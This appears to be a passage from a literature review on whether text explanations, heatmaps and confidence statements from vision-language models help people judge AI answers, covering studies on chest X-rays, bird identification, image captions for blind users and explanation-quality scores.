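Few studies from 2025 or 2026 have lay people predict what a current VLM will do. *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and found that few studied trust through interaction with users. More often, researchers used other AI models in place of people, probably because user studies are expensive and hard to organise. These substitutes may not behave like people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used as an observer can predict another model's answers without using the explanation. If it does, its success is weak evidence of how much a person would learn from the text.

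In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and Joshi, 2025), one of the closest recent studies, people judged whether a VLM's answer was correct without seeing the image. But they judged individual answers and didn't predict how the model would respond to new images. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation, and were told not to give their own answers instead. That study covered only text questions.

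Other recent work measures how well people think they understand a model. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps that explained AI predictions, once alone and once with text that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about them. With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The experiment didn't test whether people's understanding was correct, so the higher ratings could reflect better understanding or more confidence in a wrong picture of the model. The text also gave people reasons for trust that were unrelated to understanding the model. For example, the text beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board cited an earlier study in which such heatmaps raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%.

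People still seem to overestimate these systems. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), participants often assumed that an AI's wrong answers to visual questions were correct. When they disagreed with an answer, they sometimes doubted their own judgement or found a reason why the AI might be right. The greyscale participants, however, usually recognised wrong answers. This difference may be due to how obvious the errors were or what people expect of newer AI.

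Text might be more useful if it described a model's behaviour in general instead of justifying one answer at a time. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, 2023) tested this by telling people about a model's systematic errors. In a bird classification task, this helped them correct one group of mistakes that most people without the description missed. Overall accuracy improved in two of the three tasks, but not significantly in the third, which used satellite images.

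Current VLMs may be predictable enough for this approach. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that VLM mistakes fall into a small set of recurring types. When two VLMs both got a question wrong, they made the same type of mistake in up to 71–76% of cases, and a smaller model could learn to predict the type from the image and question alone. No one has tested whether a person could learn the same patterns from a written description.

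## Do explanations help people decide when to accept an answer?

An explanation helps people decide whether to accept a vision model's answers if it increases the combined number of right answers they accept and wrong answers they reject. Written explanations often lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. In a study of chest X-rays, doctors and medical students preferred written explanations to heatmaps but caught fewer of the system's mistakes when using the written ones.

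Average accuracy can hide this. If a system is right with probability p, and people accept a share a of its right answers and reject a share r of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose the system is right 70% of the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and reject 50% of its wrong ones. Their decisions are then correct 56% + 15% = 71% of the time. If an explanation raises acceptance of right answers to 83% but lowers rejection of wrong ones to 43%, decision accuracy is still 71%, although people accept more wrong answers. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise decision accuracy from 77% to 79%, and the explanation would look like an improvement.

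### Chest X-rays with text, a heatmap or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. Participants also received some information about the patient and marked the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

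Each person judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. One block had no explanations, and the others had saliency maps, text explanations, or both. The researchers told participants that each block used a different AI model, so that their opinion of one model would not affect their opinion of the next. In fact, the same classifier made every prediction, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 70% of the time.

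Like the 2016 bird captioning system, the explainer generates a sentence from the classifier's image features and its predicted finding. It learned from explanations in radiology reports, which link a finding to evidence such as its location and size, so its sentences imitate how certain or cautious radiologists sound. The heatmaps come from applying Grad-CAM to the classifier.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants with only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a map. Participants agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when they had only text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

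The results for wrong advice come from only 24 X-rays, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for variation among participants and among images. Some of the study's differences were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

### When the advice and the explanation don't match

An explanation can contain correct information even when the advice is wrong. For example, the advice might wrongly suggest pneumonia while the text accurately describes a shadow on the lung. Three expert radiologists therefore rated the explanations separately from the advice, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the text or map pointed to findings that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues make clear that these ratings measure clinical accuracy, not faithfulness.

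The researchers called the lower-rated half of the explanations incorrect and the upper half correct, which gives four combinations:

| Advice | Explanation | Name in the study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Convincing | Participants who marked the finding as present were most likely to choose "definitely" |
| Right | Incorrect | Confusing | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with a map and 5.7 points higher than with both |
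| Wrong | Correct | Misleading | With text, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than with no explanation |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Revealing | People who rightly disagreed with the system found maps more useful the worse the maps were |

The second and third rows show the same tendency. People were more willing to follow advice that came with a text explanation, which helped them when the advice was good but the explanation was poor, and hurt them when the advice was bad but the explanation was good.

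In the convincing and revealing cases, the explanation's quality is a clue to whether the advice is right. Text and a map together helped most in these cases, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, 4.5 points over a map alone and 7.1 points over text alone. Text alone was about a point worse than no explanation, even where explanations should have helped most.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people trust text too much because it sounds assertive or human. The explainer's design may also contribute. Its text generator receives the predicted finding and was trained on sentences that support such findings, so it can write a normal-sounding report for a wrong finding. A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray is easier to recognise as a mistake. The study didn't test either account.

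A developer can't show only convincing and revealing explanations, because that would require knowing whether the advice is right. Making every explanation more accurate wouldn't solve the problem, because it would make some revealing explanations misleading.

### What the doctors preferred

After the last block, participants ranked the four versions of the system:

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first |
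|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% |

Participants ranked text best on average, although slightly more of them put the combination first. They also rated text highest on all five survey qualities, including trust and transparency. They ranked maps below having no explanation, even though they had caught more errors with maps than with text.

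Participants also estimated that the version with maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although both used the same classifier and were equally accurate. People who overestimate a system's reliability have less reason to check its advice, which may be why participants accepted more mistakes with text.

People also rated text as the most useful explanation on individual X-rays, and they rated all explanations higher when they agreed with the advice. A developer choosing by these ratings would probably choose text alone. People also took longer when they had an explanation, averaging 36.0 seconds per case without one, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

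### Right and wrong explanations for birdwatchers

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who know a subject notice bad explanations. It studied 136 people, most of whom had some interest in birds or nature. A short identification quiz divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

Each participant identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and explanation. The researchers selected three examples of each combination of right or wrong answer and correct or incorrect explanation, so the system was right half the time. Some participants saw explanations in the form of sentences from a version of the 2016 bird captioning system. Others saw the three training images most similar to the photograph, as measured by the system's features.

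Here, a sentence counted as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the predicted species, even if it was wrong about the bird in the photograph. In the X-ray study, the radiologists instead checked explanations against the image.

The experts who received sentences identified 48.2% of the birds alone and 56.9% with the system's help, which was also better than the system did alone. The non-experts improved from 6.3% to 45.8%. Much of their improvement probably came from copying the system, since always accepting its advice would have scored 50%. The non-experts' final accuracy was 48.8% with correct sentences and 42.9% with incorrect ones.

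Morrison and colleagues also measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. For non-experts, the first rate differed by only 3 points between correct and incorrect sentences, which was not significant, though a regression found a borderline difference between experts and non-experts in how much correct sentences helped. The second rate is hard to interpret for non-experts, because the 28 who received sentences gave only 21 right answers in total before seeing any advice.

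Experts kept their right answers more often than non-experts did. Whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on how often experts did this when it was a sentence, but it had a large effect when the explanation was a set of example images. When the advice was wrong, experts kept their own right answer 57% of the time if the images didn't match the predicted species, but only 29% if they did. Mismatched images thus worked as a warning, much like the poor heatmaps in the X-ray study. However, many of the mismatched sets showed several different species, which is easier to notice than one wrong detail in a sentence.

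The tone of the explanations made no significant difference, whether it was confident ("definitely", "clearly"), tentative ("might be", "appears to be") or neutral. The researchers assigned the tone without regard to whether the advice was right, so participants had good reason to ignore it. In a survey afterwards, 31 people wrote that they would want the tone to depend on the system's confidence, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether advice with explanations was better than advice alone.

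### Captions for people who can't see the picture

A blind person who uses a captioning system usually can't check its output, whereas a doctor can look at the X-ray again and a birdwatcher can look at the bird. In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) began by observing six blind or visually impaired people as they read 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that this could happen, and the captions included statements of confidence.

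Participants still tended to believe the captions and made up details to reconcile them with the tweets. One tweet by Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that the country's best days were over. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began with a warning that the system was not really confident, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman suggested that the photograph might show an older man on a skateboard, which would fit the tweet's message.

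The same woman had said she only half trusted the captions and always asked her daughter to check a picture before sharing it. Yet she said she would probably have shared this one as a photograph of a skateboarder. Another participant lost confidence after hearing how wrong some captions were, but still preferred more information that might be wrong to less that was reliable. How much people said they trusted the captions was therefore a poor guide to how they treated a particular one.

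MacLeod and colleagues then tested different ways to express uncertainty with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Captions stated either the chance of being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", or the chance of being wrong, in this case 20%. Half the participants received numbers and half received phrases such as "I'm really confident".

The wording didn't change people's overall trust in the captions, and numbers worked no differently from phrases. But stating the chance of error affected how much people thought a caption helped them understand the image, on a scale from 1 to 5:

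| Fit between caption and tweet | Caption states the chance of being right | Caption states the chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Poor | 3.8 | 3.4 |

People who were told the chance of error also trusted the poorly fitting captions less (1.8 compared with 2.0 on a three-point scale). This doubt was justified, since all four of those captions were wrong. MacLeod and colleagues recommend stating the chance of error because it encourages doubt where it is needed.

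But a caption can fit a tweet and still be wrong. One tweet asked for wildlife photographs, and its caption described a bear swimming when the picture showed two otters. The researchers classed the caption as a good fit, so the recommended wording may have made people rely on it slightly more even though it was false. The differences are small, and the statistical tests seem to treat several ratings from each person as independent. The experiment also recorded only opinions, so it doesn't show whether the wording would stop anyone from sharing the wrong picture.

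The stated confidence was itself unreliable, and no choice of wording can correct that. One caption gave a 98% chance that a picture showed a horse in a field, but the picture showed an alligator on a golf course.

### Scoring an explanation before showing it

In *Believing without Seeing*, He and colleagues tried to give people a more useful number by having other models check the explanation. One score, called visual fidelity, measures agreement with the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation's claims about the picture into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is wearing a helmet, and then answers them from the image:

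visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions

An explanation can describe the picture accurately but leave out what matters. The second score, contrastiveness, therefore measures how well the explanation rules out the other possible answers. The method hides any mention of the answers in the explanation. A language model that judges whether one text supports another then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

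contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all answers

For example, a VLM had to choose whether a photograph showed morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It wrongly chose noon, explaining that there was a clock on a building and that the shadows suggested the sun was at its peak. Half of the details in the explanation passed the check, so its visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98, but because it didn't give the time on the clock, it also supported "afternoon" at 0.72. It gave almost no support to the other two options. Its contrastiveness was therefore about 0.57, and the product of the two scores was about 0.29.

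To test whether such scores help, the researchers showed online workers questions with a VLM's answers and explanations, but not the images. The workers judged whether each answer was correct or chose "unsure". Each condition had 30 workers, and each worker judged ten answers, half of them correct. The VLM was LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and the questions in this table came from A-OKVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge.

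| Shown with the explanation | Correct judgments | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Product of the scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

(The first column of figures leaves out "unsure" responses.)

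The product worked best, reducing over-reliance by 15.4 points. A random number reduced it by 10.0 points, so much of that drop may simply reflect greater caution when people see any score. But the product also led people to reject fewer right answers, while the random number led them to reject more. This is better evidence that the product helped, because people told right answers from wrong ones more accurately, which greater caution alone can't explain. People shown the product still accepted 45.3% of the wrong answers.

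People's judgments were broadly similar when He and colleagues showed the same scores under a different name, or simply as the AI's confidence. They seem to have treated each score as a general measure of reliability. When people saw a list of which details the checker had confirmed and which it had not, 68.6% of their judgments were correct, compared with 62.9% when they saw the visual fidelity score alone. A similar list of the alternatives that the explanation failed to rule out did not help.

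The benefit also appeared on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. Correct judgments rose from 59.4% without a score to 64.7% with the visual fidelity score and 69.1% with the list of details. The study did not specifically recruit blind people, however, and people who rely on such descriptions every day may use the scores differently.

In a supplementary study, explanations clearly made people more willing to judge an answer, but there was little sign that they judged better. Seven groups working on A-OKVQA first saw only the question and the answer, and 63% to 86% of their responses were "unsure". After they read the explanation, but before they saw any score, this fell to between 17% and 38%. Those who gave a judgment were right about as often before the explanation as after it, averaging roughly 59% and 60% across the groups. This comparison is imperfect, because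 people probably made early judgments only on the easier questions.

The scores are less useful when the checker is stronger than the model being checked, as GPT-4o was, because a developer could have the stronger model answer the question instead. But visual fidelity also separated LLaVA's right answers from its wrong ones when a different model of similar size did the checking. Whichever model does the checking, a high score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, because the checker never examines the VLM itself.

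The scores also did not work equally well everywhere. For GPT-4o's answers to VizWiz questions, their product was higher on average for answers marked wrong than for answers marked right. This was partly because some valid answers had been marked wrong. An expert checked 20 answers that were marked wrong but had high visual fidelity, and found that 12 were valid, such as "downtown Toronto" where the reference answer was "tall buildings".

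### Recent trials of explanations and stated uncertainty

More recent systems seem to produce the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a multimodal AI system, with and without textual explanations. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, which was not a significant difference. The study's combined measure of appropriate reliance improved by 2.1 to 3.8 points, but only because people followed good advice more often. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

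Expertise may partly protect people against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI advice. With explanations written by a language model, lay people deferred more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. This fits the bird study, where experts were more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer.

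An explanation that looks well supported can still mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted its correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted its incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The answers with citations may also have been more persuasive in other ways, so the citations might not account for the whole difference.

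Systems can also state their uncertainty in words, though the effects of this are less clear. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared ordinary explanations of an AI system's verdict, explanations of why the system was uncertain, and only a number for its uncertainty. All participants could also open the documents the system had used. They overwhelmingly named these documents as most useful, whether or not they had an explanation and whether or not the advice was right. Participants who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents. When the question is about a picture, the equivalent source is the picture itself, which blind users can't consult.
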